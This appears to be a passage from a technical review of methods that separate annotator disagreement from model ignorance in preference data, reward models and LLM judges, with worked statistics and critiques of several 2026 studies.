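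Bergna and colleagues first prove that the predictive distribution does not determine how its variance splits between noise and uncertainty about the signal. Suppose a prediction is normal with variance $s^2$. For any $a$ between 0 and $s^2$, one can write it as the sum of an uncertain signal with variance $a$ and independent noise with variance $s^2-a$. The prediction is the same for every $a$, so training a network only to predict noisy observations does not favor one split over another. They acknowledge that assumptions linking different inputs can still identify a split.

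Their solution is to give the network two additional training targets, the noiseless signal and the noise variance, which are known at every input because the data are synthetic. One output is a distribution over the signal, and the variance of that distribution is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Another output estimates the noise level. Combining the two gives the prediction for a new observation. On a real dataset, the network receives only the data.

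The noise output is biased slightly low. The network learns the logarithm of the variance, so when the variance is uncertain, its best output is the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average. If the variance is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.04, the best output is 0.02, but the correct aleatoric value is 0.025.

Bergna and colleagues used real data to test whether the epistemic estimate improves the choice of what to measure next. They adapted two prior-fitted networks, TabICL and TabPFN, and compared a decoupled version of each with a version tuned on the same synthetic tasks but without the additional targets.

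The first test on real data was a search for good settings for other learning algorithms, trying 100 settings one after another. The decoupled TabICL did better than its tuned counterpart on five of eight problems, and the decoupled TabPFN did better than its own on four. Each result is an average over ten runs, and none of the 16 differences exceeds two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. In a wider comparison of 22 combinations of model and selection rule, the decoupled TabICL came first with an average rank of 7.0. The decoupled TabPFN, using the same rule, had an average rank of 13.4, behind its tuned counterpart at 11.9 and barely ahead of random search at 13.6.

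Comparing uncertainty estimates within one model isolates their effect better, because everything else stays the same. With the decoupled TabICL, using the epistemic estimate instead of the total improved the average rank from 8.9 to 8.0 under one selection rule and from 13.5 to 11.4 under another. These gains are modest, given that ranks run to 22.

These problems are also less independent of the generator than their use of real datasets suggests. In six of the eight, Bergna and colleagues made the noise depend on a single setting, the share of the data used in each round of training. The noise in their synthetic tasks usually depends on a single input too. This part of the test is therefore close to a matched one and provides little evidence about noise with a different structure.

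In the second test, the models chose 1,024 data points to label from each of five real datasets. The decoupled versions had lower prediction error in seven of ten comparisons, but by at most about 1 per cent. Together, the results fit the claim that separating the two uncertainties helps when noise is large, but they are too small and uneven to show that the learned split is accurate on real data.

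The same approach could work for preferences, with the true preference probability as an additional training target. The network would then rely on its generator's assumptions wherever the votes don't determine the answer. For example, anonymous votes don't determine how much of the variance is between annotators and how much is within them.

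## Methods tested on synthetic data and then on human labels

Three studies from 2026 each tested a method on synthetic data and then applied it to human labels. Comparing the two steps shows how much of a synthetic result holds when the true answers are unknown.

### Separate outputs for disagreement and ignorance

Ensembles compute both parts of their uncertainty from the same predicted probabilities. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* instead proposes a network with two outputs, or *heads*. One head learns the pool's average preference on a pair, and the other learns a proxy for how much preferences vary. The heads train on separate *gradient paths*. A gradient is the calculation of how to change each parameter to reduce an error. In most networks, an error in one output changes parameters that the other output also uses, but separate paths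 prevent this. The abstract describes the model as *credal*, a term for methods that represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

On synthetic data from a generator with closed-form ground truth, the model ranked pairs by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline, and by aleatoric uncertainty about as well. The human data came from HelpSteer3, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes as more than 40,000 human-annotated samples from areas such as science, coding and multilingual tasks. On a subset where annotators disagreed, the baseline's two uncertainty estimates were tightly correlated, and the new model decorrelated them. The abstract gives no figures for any of these results.

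The synthetic test compared each estimate with its true value. The human test compared the two estimates with each other and found them uncorrelated, which does not show that either estimate measures anything, because two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (not the similarly titled paper on classifiers discussed earlier), Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) built a related network for classifying text. A fixed language model turns a restaurant review into a list of numbers, which separate heads take as input. The aleatoric head trains on disagreement among human annotators. If three of five annotators call a remark about the food positive and two choose "unknown", the target is the entropy of a 60–40 split, or 0.67 nats. The epistemic head trains on the size of the model's own errors.

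They prove that neither head's training changes the other's parameters, but acknowledge that the heads' outputs may still be correlated. If the model makes more errors on items that annotators disagree on, two heads that learn their targets well will produce correlated estimates.

The table shows rank correlations on the restaurant reviews, including versions of the network with one component changed.

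| Version | Between the two estimates | Epistemic estimate and prediction error | Aleatoric estimate and annotators' entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Full model | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Language model also trained | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| No training on disagreement | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Without training on disagreement, the model's two estimates stayed almost uncorrelated, but its aleatoric estimate became worse than the ensemble's. Anyone who chose between this model and the ensemble only by how uncorrelated their estimates were would have picked the one that was worse at finding disagreement.

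The opposite mistake is also possible, because the correct values may themselves be correlated. Return to the earlier example of a single pair with a Beta posterior, and write $m$ for its mean and $N$ for the sum of its two parameters. The variance splits into

$$\text{epistemic} = \frac{m(1-m)}{N+1}, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{N\,m(1-m)}{N+1},$$

so the aleatoric part is always $N$ times the epistemic part. Suppose that every pair has three votes and the prior is uniform, which makes $N$ equal to 5. A 2–1 vote gives 0.040 and 0.200, while a 3–0 vote gives 0.027 and 0.133. The two correct values rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of exactly 1, and a method that decorrelated them would be introducing an error.

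A reward model also learns about each pair from votes on similar pairs, so the amount of evidence it has varies even among pairs with the same number of votes. The correct correlation on HelpSteer3 is therefore unknown but probably below 1. A synthetic data generator can make the correct correlation zero by varying its settings independently. A good method should then produce uncorrelated estimates, but this reasoning doesn't apply to human data.

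Decorrelation between the two estimates does matter for the study's proposed routing rule, which determines whether to add annotators for a pair or preserve the disagreement. If the estimates ranked pairs identically, few pairs would be high in one and low in the other, so the rule would rarely have a clear basis for choosing between the actions.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested a similar rule on 500 questions, some of which had several valid answers. They divided the questions into four groups by whether each estimate was high or low. With their model, the groups had 118 to 136 questions each. They treat this balance as a success, but random numbers split at the median would also produce nearly equal groups. The model's accuracy is better evidence that the epistemic estimates carried information about mistakes. It was 76 and 83 per cent in the two groups with low epistemic estimates, and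 66 and 60 per cent in the two with high ones.

For preferences, the corresponding evidence is a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, in which the rule routed pairs "in the predicted direction". Such a simulation hides votes that people have already cast and later reveals them as if a developer had just bought them. It can test whether more votes change the estimates where the rule predicts they will. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes don't even reveal whether disagreement is stable, so the simulation can't show that the disagreement the rule preserves comes from values.

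### Why votes leave a reward's mean and variance open

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* deals only with disagreement and offers no epistemic estimate. It concerns the mean-and-variance reward models described earlier, which treat a response's score as normally distributed. If two responses have means $r_1$ and $r_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the preference probability is

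$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The paper proves that two changes leave every preference probability as it was. One adds the same constant to all the means. The other multiplies all the means and all the standard deviations by the same positive number.

For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2 give a preference probability of 0.76, and so do means of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 4. The variance of each score is 4 in the first model and 16 in the second, and no number of votes can show which is right. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance, which leaves only the constant added to every score undetermined.

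The formula also allows a different constant and multiplier for each prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Suppose that scores on political questions vary twice as much as scores on cooking questions, and that the gaps between mean scores are also twice as large. The votes would look the same as if both topics had the smaller gaps and the smaller variation. So one cannot tell from votes alone which prompts have the most variable scores, unless the model includes an assumption that links prompts.

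If a prompt has only two responses, different splits of the noise between them can also give the same preference probability. Standard deviations of 2 and 2 give the same probability as 1 and 2.65, because the squares add up to 8 in both cases.

### How two thresholds settle it

The proposed solution adds information about single responses. Imagine two fixed quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and a higher one, $\tau_2$. An *anchor label* records whether a response's score, drawn afresh with its noise, reached a given threshold. The probability of reaching threshold $\tau_k$ is

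$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Write $z_k$ for $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the point on the normal curve that corresponds to $q_k$. Then $r-\tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r-\tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $r$ and gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that reaches the lower one 69 per cent of the time and the upper one 31 per cent of the time has a $z_1$ of 0.5 and a $z_2$ of −0.5, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A response that reaches them 98 and 2 per cent of the time also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is 0.5. A single threshold would give one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

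The distance between the thresholds sets the unit of measurement. Moving them to −2 and 2 while keeping the same percentages would double every mean and standard deviation. The thresholds also have to be the same for all prompts so that scores on political and cooking questions are comparable.

The researchers generated prompts and responses as lists of ten random numbers and used fixed nonlinear functions to compute the true mean and standard deviation of each score. They drew five votes per pair (the paper later gives ten) and trained on 10,000 pairs. The anchor labels came from fresh draws of the same noisy scores, as the proof requires. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, two simulated annotators would agree on about 72 per cent of pairs, within the range that Melo and colleagues give for people.

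The researchers compared a Bradley-Terry model, a mean-and-variance model trained on votes alone, and the same model with anchor labels added. Over 20 random seeds, the version with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations best. It improved with more anchor labels, and it still outperformed the version without anchors when up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels were wrong.

The paper mainly measured recovery by the correlation between estimated and true values. It proves that votes leave a common multiplier undetermined, but correlation can't detect this multiplier because it ignores overall scale. To support its claim that two anchors are enough, the paper includes a plot of estimated against true values, which can detect the multiplier.

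Correlation is still informative about differences between prompts. About a third of the variation in the simulation's true standard deviations depends on the prompt alone, and this is the part that votes do not determine. The anchors supply the missing information, so they should raise the correlation. The simulation is therefore a reasonable matched test of the method, although most of the true standard deviations lie between about 0.8 and 2.2, a narrower range than the settings of 0.01 to 3 suggest.

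### What changed with real preference datasets

The researchers then trained language models of three sizes on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. People supplied the votes in the first three datasets. In PersonalLLM the votes came from ten reward models, and each model's vote went to the response it scored higher. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded every pair whose votes were evenly split, which removed the most divided pairs.

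The datasets don't include the true variance of scores, so the estimates can't be compared with it. They also lack suitable anchor labels, so the researchers made some by scoring each response with either Skywork, an external reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a grader. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

This departs from the theory, because the convergence proof assumes that every response has some chance of falling below, between or above the thresholds. An external score is either above a threshold or below it, so a given response always gets the same anchor labels, and $q_k$ is 0 or 1. A flexible enough network could fit these fixed labels by learning the right means and shrinking every standard deviation towards zero. In practice, the divided votes and the network's inability to predict the external scores exactly prevent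 this. The estimated standard deviation may therefore include some of the network's ignorance about Skywork's or DeepSeek's scores, even though it is supposed to measure disagreement among people.

The results on human data are mainly accuracies on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The table gives results for the smallest language model on one of them, RewardBench. The last column shows the range across the three sources of anchor labels.

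| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance, votes only | Mean and variance, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The largest gains are on MultiPref, where the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. On the other benchmark, PPE-P, anchors raised this model's accuracy by at most 2.2 points over votes alone. The largest language model gained 2 to 5 points on RewardBench with MultiPref. With HelpSteer2, it scored 88.2 per cent without anchors and 87.6 to 88.8 per cent with them.

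These gains don't show that anchors made the variance estimates correct, because the anchor labels also carry information about which responses are good. Skywork alone scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, well above every model it helped to train. To separate the two explanations, one would need a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same votes and the same anchor labels, and the study doesn't include one. (Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. A medium-sized model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from the weaker DeepSeek grader reached 83.8 per cent, while the grader itself reached 81.7.)

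The paper also reports that a model's estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated when it trained on votes alone and less correlated with anchors, and takes this as evidence that anchors disentangle quality from disagreement. The same objection applies here as for HelpSteer3. The true means and standard deviations are nearly unrelated in the simulation, so a low correlation is correct there, but they may well be related among real responses, for example if people agree more about terrible answers than about decent ones.

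A further experiment gives some indirect support to the variance estimates. The researchers had a small language model write up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, used their reward model to pick the best response, and had a separate, larger reward model grade it. They could rank responses by mean score or by a low quantile, such as $r-s$, which penalises a high standard deviation. Lower quantiles led to better grades, so the estimated standard deviations helped to avoid bad choices, at least according to the larger model's grades. They would help in this way whether they measured disagreement among people or the network's own ignorance.

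### Correcting a language model that stands in for experts

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, estimates both uncertainties for an *LLM judge*, a large language model that evaluates items in place of human experts. Experts can label only a fraction of the items, so Lail uses the estimates to look for those where the judge's ignorance is greatest.

The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide among several labels. A statistical model then treats that prediction as if it were worth a certain number of expert labels, which Lail calls its *trust*. If the prediction for an item is $\hat q$, the trust is $\lambda$ and the experts' labels so far have counts $c$, the belief about the pool's true distribution is

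$$p \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\lambda \hat q + c).$$

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and updating it only takes addition. Suppose the judge predicts 60, 30 and 10 per cent for three labels and has a trust of 5, so its prediction counts as 3, 1.5 and 0.5 labels. If one expert then chooses the first label and three choose the second, the totals become 4, 4.5 and 0.5, and the estimated shares become 44, 50 and 6 per cent.

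The entropy formula derived earlier for the Beta distribution also works here, with one term for each label. It gives an epistemic part of 0.16 nats before the four labels and 0.09 after. The aleatoric part rises only from 0.74 to 0.77.

A regression estimates the trust from features of each item, such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its predictions vary when the prompt changes, and how closely the item resembles those that experts have already labeled. The regression needs only ordinary expert labels. If these often differ from the judge's predictions by more than chance would explain, the trust goes down. Lail treats both disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in a single annotator's labels as aleatoric.

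Experts are usually given the items with the highest total entropy, but another vote on those items does not always reduce error the most. In the earlier table of Beta posteriors, a pair with 18 votes split evenly has a higher total entropy than a pair with two votes that agree, yet one more vote would reduce the expected squared error about 13 times as much on the pair with two votes.

### Simulations that kept to the model and broke it

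Lail first ran a matched simulation of 2,000 items, each with between zero and ten labels, using data that followed the Dirichlet model exactly. Each rule selected a tenth of the items for labeling, and Lail measured how far it fell short of the best possible reduction in error. Ranking by entropy lost 34.8 percentage points relative to ranking by the estimated value of a label when items differed only in their number of labels, and lost nothing when those numbers were also equal. When trust varied very widely, ranking by entropy fell 81 points short of the best choice, barely better than random selection, which fell 85 points short.

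In the mismatched simulation, the judge's accuracy varied with its familiarity with an item, and Lail corrupted its stated confidence to different degrees. One of Lail's two failed predictions was that a regression using only the label counts would withstand every form of corruption. It failed when stated confidence carried no information and the judge's accuracy varied without any visible sign. There, a regression that relied on features from the judge had an advantage over entropy of only 3.6 points, compared with about 50 in most other conditions. Adding a moderately good measure of familiarity that did not come from the judge raised the advantage to 23.5 points. This is less than half of the advantage in most other conditions, although Lail describes it as recovering most of it.

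The other failed prediction was that the regression would give stated confidence steadily less weight as the corruption increased. Instead, the weight grew at first, fell to zero when confidence was uninformative, and changed sign when confidence was inverted, because the regression could still use a signal that was reliably backwards. Lail cautions that the sizes of these effects depend on the generator and don't predict effects in real use.

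### Dice with known bias

The next experiment used a real language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, as the judge. Lail created 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases and gave the judge a description of each. A quarter of the descriptions contained no information about the bias, and the others ranged from a weak hint to nearly complete information. The judge predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and up to ten actual rolls served as expert labels.

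A die's true entropy represents disagreement in the pool. The judge's error represents its ignorance, and is the total absolute difference between the estimated and true shares, from 0 to 2. The rank correlations were as follows.

| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate follows its own true value and not the other one, which is stronger evidence than a low correlation between the estimates would be. The two true values had a correlation of −0.23, so a method that forced its estimates to be uncorrelated would have been slightly wrong here too.

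The estimated and true values are both entropies, so their sizes can also be compared. As rolls accumulated, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The average aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, slightly below the true value of 0.892. The aleatoric estimate barely changed as the epistemic estimate fell, so the method counted little ignorance as disagreement.

The judge's stated confidence did not track its error. With no information about a die, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the description revealed only that the die was weighted, its confidence was 0.4, although its error was about the same. With nearly complete information, its error was close to zero, but its confidence was only 15.

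Two features of the experiment made separation easier than it would be with people. First, the regression received the type of description as an input, which clearly indicated how much the judge had been told. Second, die rolls don't reflect stable tastes. They resemble the choices of the identical coin-flippers described earlier, so the experiment can't show how the method handles a pool split into opposed camps.

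Separating disagreement from ignorance also brought no measurable benefit in choosing which dice to investigate. Total entropy already had a correlation of 0.57 with error, because the judge predicted equal shares when it had no information. Chance variation hid any difference between the selection rules.

### Human disagreement about inference

Lail took human labels from ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Unlike preference data, ChaosNLI records judgments about inference and has a great many labels for every item.

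Lail divided the labels for each item into two halves of 50. One half supplied the zero to ten labels that the method learned from and the labels then acquired under each rule. The other half was the reference for measuring error. Two such halves differ by 0.158 on average through sampling alone. The judge's predictions were off by 0.458, while its stated confidence averaged 90.

Each rule selected 311 items, a tenth of the total. The table shows the total error that the purchased labels removed on those items, and how that total differs from the one achieved by ranking items by the entropy of the judge's prediction. The ranges contain 95 per cent of the results when Lail redrew the labels.

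| Rule for choosing items | Error removed | Difference from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part (mutual information) | 15.0 | +6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 | +6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Expected gain from one more label | 12.7 | +4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Random | 8.3 | +0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 | |

The epistemic ranking removed 83 per cent more error than entropy did, and entropy did no better than chance. But Lail's planned main comparison, between entropy and the expected gain from one more label, was inconclusive. The 83 per cent comes from an exploratory comparison among seven rules, so it deserves less confidence than its range suggests.

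The bigger limitation is that counting labels alone worked almost as well. The regression gave nearly every item the same trust, equivalent to about five labels. An item's evidence is its trust plus its label count, so when trust is equal, the epistemic ranking mostly follows the count. Lail had varied the counts by hiding labels, so the disagreement was real but much of the variation in ignorance was artificial.

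It did not test whether the method can find items on which the judge is unusually ignorant for reasons other than a lack of labels. Lail had expected the rules to differ only if trust varied more than it did. That prediction was wrong because Lail had overlooked the effect of the counts.

### What carried over

In the matched simulation with equal trust, ranking by entropy fell about a third short of the achievable reduction in error. On ChaosNLI, it fell 45 per cent short of the reduction achieved by the epistemic ranking. The two figures have slightly different baselines and the second is imprecise, but the problem the simulation predicted also appeared with human labels, at a similar size. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to confirming a synthetic result on human data.

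The comparison was possible because Lail used nearly the same measure in both settings, the amount of error that extra labels removed. The other two studies used different measures for synthetic data and human labels.

| Study | Measured on synthetic data | Measured on real labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* | Match between each estimate and its true value | Correlation between the two estimates, and the direction of routing |
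| *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* | Match with the true means and standard deviations, and accuracy of predicted votes | Accuracy on benchmarks, and grades from another reward model |
| Lail | Match with true disagreement and error, and error removed by extra labels | Error removed by extra labels |

Anchor guidance also improved predictions on human labels, but its ability to recover the variance has not been tested on them. Although the separate heads still produced distinct estimates on HelpSteer3, only the annotator simulation provides evidence about whether those estimates are right.

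The aleatoric estimates are the weak point in all three. Lail's ChaosNLI experiment tests the choice of items to label, and the correlations between each estimate and its true value cover only the dice and the matched simulation. A fuller test of the epistemic estimates would need items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge, with enough labels on each to measure the judge's error. According to Lail, no public dataset has both.

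## What human preference data can check without known answers

Some checks need several independent votes on the same pair. A few public preference datasets contain three to five votes per pair, which is too few to determine the preference probability of any one pair, so most of these checks work only on averages over many pairs.

### How little a few votes reveal

Suppose four annotators are drawn at random from a pool that is evenly divided over a pair of responses. They will all agree 12.5 per cent of the time, because two of the 16 equally likely outcomes are unanimous. If 80 per cent of the pool prefers the first response, the four will still disagree 59 per cent of the time. Four votes therefore can't reliably show whether the pool is evenly divided or has a clear favourite.

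The obvious estimate of aleatoric variance is also biased. If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ votes for the first response, the estimate is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The average of $\hat p^2$ is $p^2$ plus the sampling variance $p(1-p)/n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(1-\hat p)\big] = p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With four votes per pair, the estimated variance is too low by a quarter on average, whatever the true probability. Multiplying it by 4/3 removes the bias across many pairs but can give impossible values for a single pair. A 2–2 vote, for example, gives a variance of 0.33, although the variance of a yes-or-no vote can't exceed 0.25.

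Entropy cannot be corrected this way. The entropy of four votes is on average 22 per cent too low when the true probability $p$ is 0.5 and 30 per cent too low when it is 0.8, so no single multiplier corrects both. No other formula removes the bias for every $p$ either, because the average of anything computed from $n$ votes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, and entropy is not a polynomial.

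### Why annotators disagree, and how steady they are

*Diverging Preferences* examines the individual votes in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing one response or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. For each pair, three to five annotators scored both responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores.

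They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs on which everyone reported only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

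The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

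They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes, not annotators' mistakes. The causes they identify are plausible, but three of the researchers who labeled the same examples agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.6). A reader also can't tell from a pair of responses whether a taste is stable. Annotators who choose at random will disagree too, and if one response is long and the other short, a reader may well attribute that disagreement to length.

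Evidence about whether preferences are stable comes mostly from outside AI. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026; not the *Position* paper discussed earlier) reviews sixty years of it. In surveys repeated months apart, many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions. People make different choices about a treatment when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. They also choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher.

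Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of two concrete responses, especially ones that differ clearly in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They are more worried about judgments of harm, political neutrality or appropriateness. In experiments on the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so without that comparison we can't attribute all of the 18.6 per cent to inconsistency.

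These findings challenge several assumptions of the generators described earlier:

- *One true reward.* A generator with no annotator types can't represent people who consistently want shorter answers than others do.
- *Disagreement only on close calls.* Bradley-Terry votes from a single reward divide when the two scores are close, and one would then expect people to report slight preferences. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.
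- *Symmetry.* In most generators, swapping the two responses changes the preference probability from $p$ to $1-p$. If annotators are sensitive to order, this fails.
- *No ties.* A generator that records only strict choices has nothing to match the ties in MultiPref.

### Predicting a vote that the model has not seen

The most direct check is to hide one annotator's vote and have the model predict it. This tests the preference probability but not how the model divides its uncertainty between disagreement and ignorance. In the first section's table, one ensemble has four members that all predict 0.5, and another has two members at 0.05 and two at 0.95. Both average 0.5, so they predict a single hidden vote equally well.

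Two hidden votes on the same pair can separate the two ensembles. The first implies that two annotators will agree half the time. The second implies that nearly everyone prefers the same response, but leaves open which one, so two annotators should agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Over many such pairs, the actual rate of agreement would show which ensemble is closer to the truth.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* includes a test of how strongly annotators say they prefer a response, not of a model's uncertainty. It uses HelpSteer3, where annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. For each pair with at least three judgments, the researchers hid one annotator's vote and kept the case only if all the others preferred the same response. They then checked whether the hidden annotator was more likely to agree when the others' average preference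 was stronger.

The hidden annotator agreed with the others in 96.35 per cent of the 3,236 cases where their average strength was at most 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases where it was higher.

The counts also show that these annotators rarely disagreed. If each pair has three judgments, a unanimous pair supplies three cases, while a 2–1 pair supplies only the case in which the dissenter is hidden. The test drew 7,165 cases from 2,467 pairs, which implies 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 divided ones, matching the 118 hidden votes that disagreed. Two annotators would then agree about 97 per cent of the time, far more than the 60 to 75 per cent that Melo and colleagues report as typical.

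Selection before release could explain the difference. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the original public version of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. If HelpSteer3 omitted pairs whose reported preferences were far apart, that would also explain why nobody dissented from a strong preference, because one vote of −1 against two of +3 spans four points. Either way, we can learn little about divided pairs from the test, because it keeps only cases where the remaining annotators agree.

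### Comparing estimates with observed disagreement

Another common check is to correlate a model's aleatoric estimates with disagreement among annotators. When there are few votes per item, even perfect estimates will get a low score. If preference probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the true aleatoric variance has a correlation of only 0.53 with the variance computed from four votes, so a method that scores 0.5 on a four-vote dataset may be nearly perfect. With 100 votes, the correlation is 0.97.

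Averaging over categories reduces this noise. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, did this with GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five annotators using 28 emotion categories. They trained only the final layer of a language model and collected 30 plausible settings of that layer to approximate a posterior. They then correlated each emotion's average aleatoric estimate with how often annotators disagreed about it.

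| Training labels | Deep ensemble | New method (95% interval) | New method on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators' votes | 0.29 | 0.49 (0.10 to 0.78) | 0.34 |
| Majority label only | 0.36 | 0.56 (0.14 to 0.84) | 0.42 |

The intervals are wide because the calculation uses only 23 categories. Majority labels, which discard the disagreement, unexpectedly gave higher correlations than the full votes, although the difference is well within the uncertainty. A correlation over categories also can't show that the model can identify which comments divide people, since rare emotions, for instance, might have both uncertain predictions and frequent disagreement.

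Inoshita and Ueno also measured how far each predicted distribution was from the annotators' votes. The distance was 0.490 for their method and 0.528 for the ensemble. But the ensemble's distance fell to 0.470 after they adjusted a single number that controls how spread out its probabilities are. The distance is computed from the whole prediction, so it would not reveal a wrong split between disagreement and ignorance.

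*Pairwise calibration* applies a similar idea to a set of reward functions, each of which represents a share of the annotator pool. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the functions that prefer the first response represent a share of the pool equal to the share that picks it. If the pool is evenly divided on a pair and only four annotators vote, even a perfect set's prediction would typically differ from the observed share by 25 percentage points. The check is still practical over many pairs, because this sampling error can be estimated from the votes and subtracted from the average squared difference.

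Functions that match the votes may not correspond to real groups of people, because anonymous votes can look the same whether people belong to opposed camps or choose at random. Matching the votes also doesn't show that the functions group the right people together across pairs. Suppose half the pool prefers brevity on one pair and half prefers humour on another. A set of functions can assign both preferences to the same half of the pool or to opposite halves and match the votes either way. Testing this requires a record of how the same people voted on both pairs.

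### Adding labels and watching the estimates

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as votes accumulate, and a developer can test this by hiding votes and revealing them in stages. A fall alone proves little, because a program that ignored how people voted and reported $1/n$ after $n$ votes would also pass, as would an ensemble whose members converged on the same mistake.

The size of the fall is more informative. Let $m_n$ be the model's predicted probability after $n$ votes and $v_n$ the variance of its belief about the true probability. If its beliefs are correct, the law of total variance requires that, on average over many pairs,

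$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m_{n+k}-m_n)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[v_n] - \mathbb{E}[v_{n+k}].$$

A uniform prior has a variance of 0.083. After two votes, the prediction is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with equal probability, so the average squared change is 0.042, which equals the average fall in the variance of the belief. If a model's estimates of epistemic variance were a tenth of the correct values, its predictions would change much more than those estimates imply.

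This check needs no true probabilities, and it tests scale, which a rank correlation does not measure. It complements the earlier check that the average aleatoric estimate does not drift as votes arrive. Neither check is conclusive, because a model that never changed its predictions or its estimates would pass both.

The GoEmotions study also added labels in stages, but it tracked accuracy rather than whether the epistemic estimates fell. Each of its 20 rounds added labels for 500 comments. Selecting comments by the epistemic part gave final accuracies of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.20 in three runs, while selecting by total entropy and selecting at random both reached about 0.46. Inoshita and Ueno attribute the failure to batches that concentrated on rare emotions. Melo and colleagues had a related problem with near-duplicate prompts. A poor result of this kind may therefore come from how the selection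 rule forms batches, even if the estimates are good.

### Higher-order calibration

The idea of using two hidden votes leads to a more general guarantee. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider models that output a distribution over possible probabilities, as ensembles and Bayesian models do. Such a model is *higher-order calibrated* if each distribution it outputs matches the actual distribution of preference probabilities across all the pairs that receive that output.

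Suppose a reward model predicts 0.5 for a thousand pairs because it can't tell them apart. In one case, annotators are evenly split on every pair. In another, they unanimously prefer the first response on half the pairs and the second response on the other half. With one vote per pair, about half the votes favor the first response in both cases. With two votes per pair from different people, the votes match about half the time in the first case and always in the second.

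(Asking two people the same question shows how pairs differ from one another. Separating stable differences between people from inconsistency within one person requires asking the same person twice, as Saravanan and colleagues showed.)

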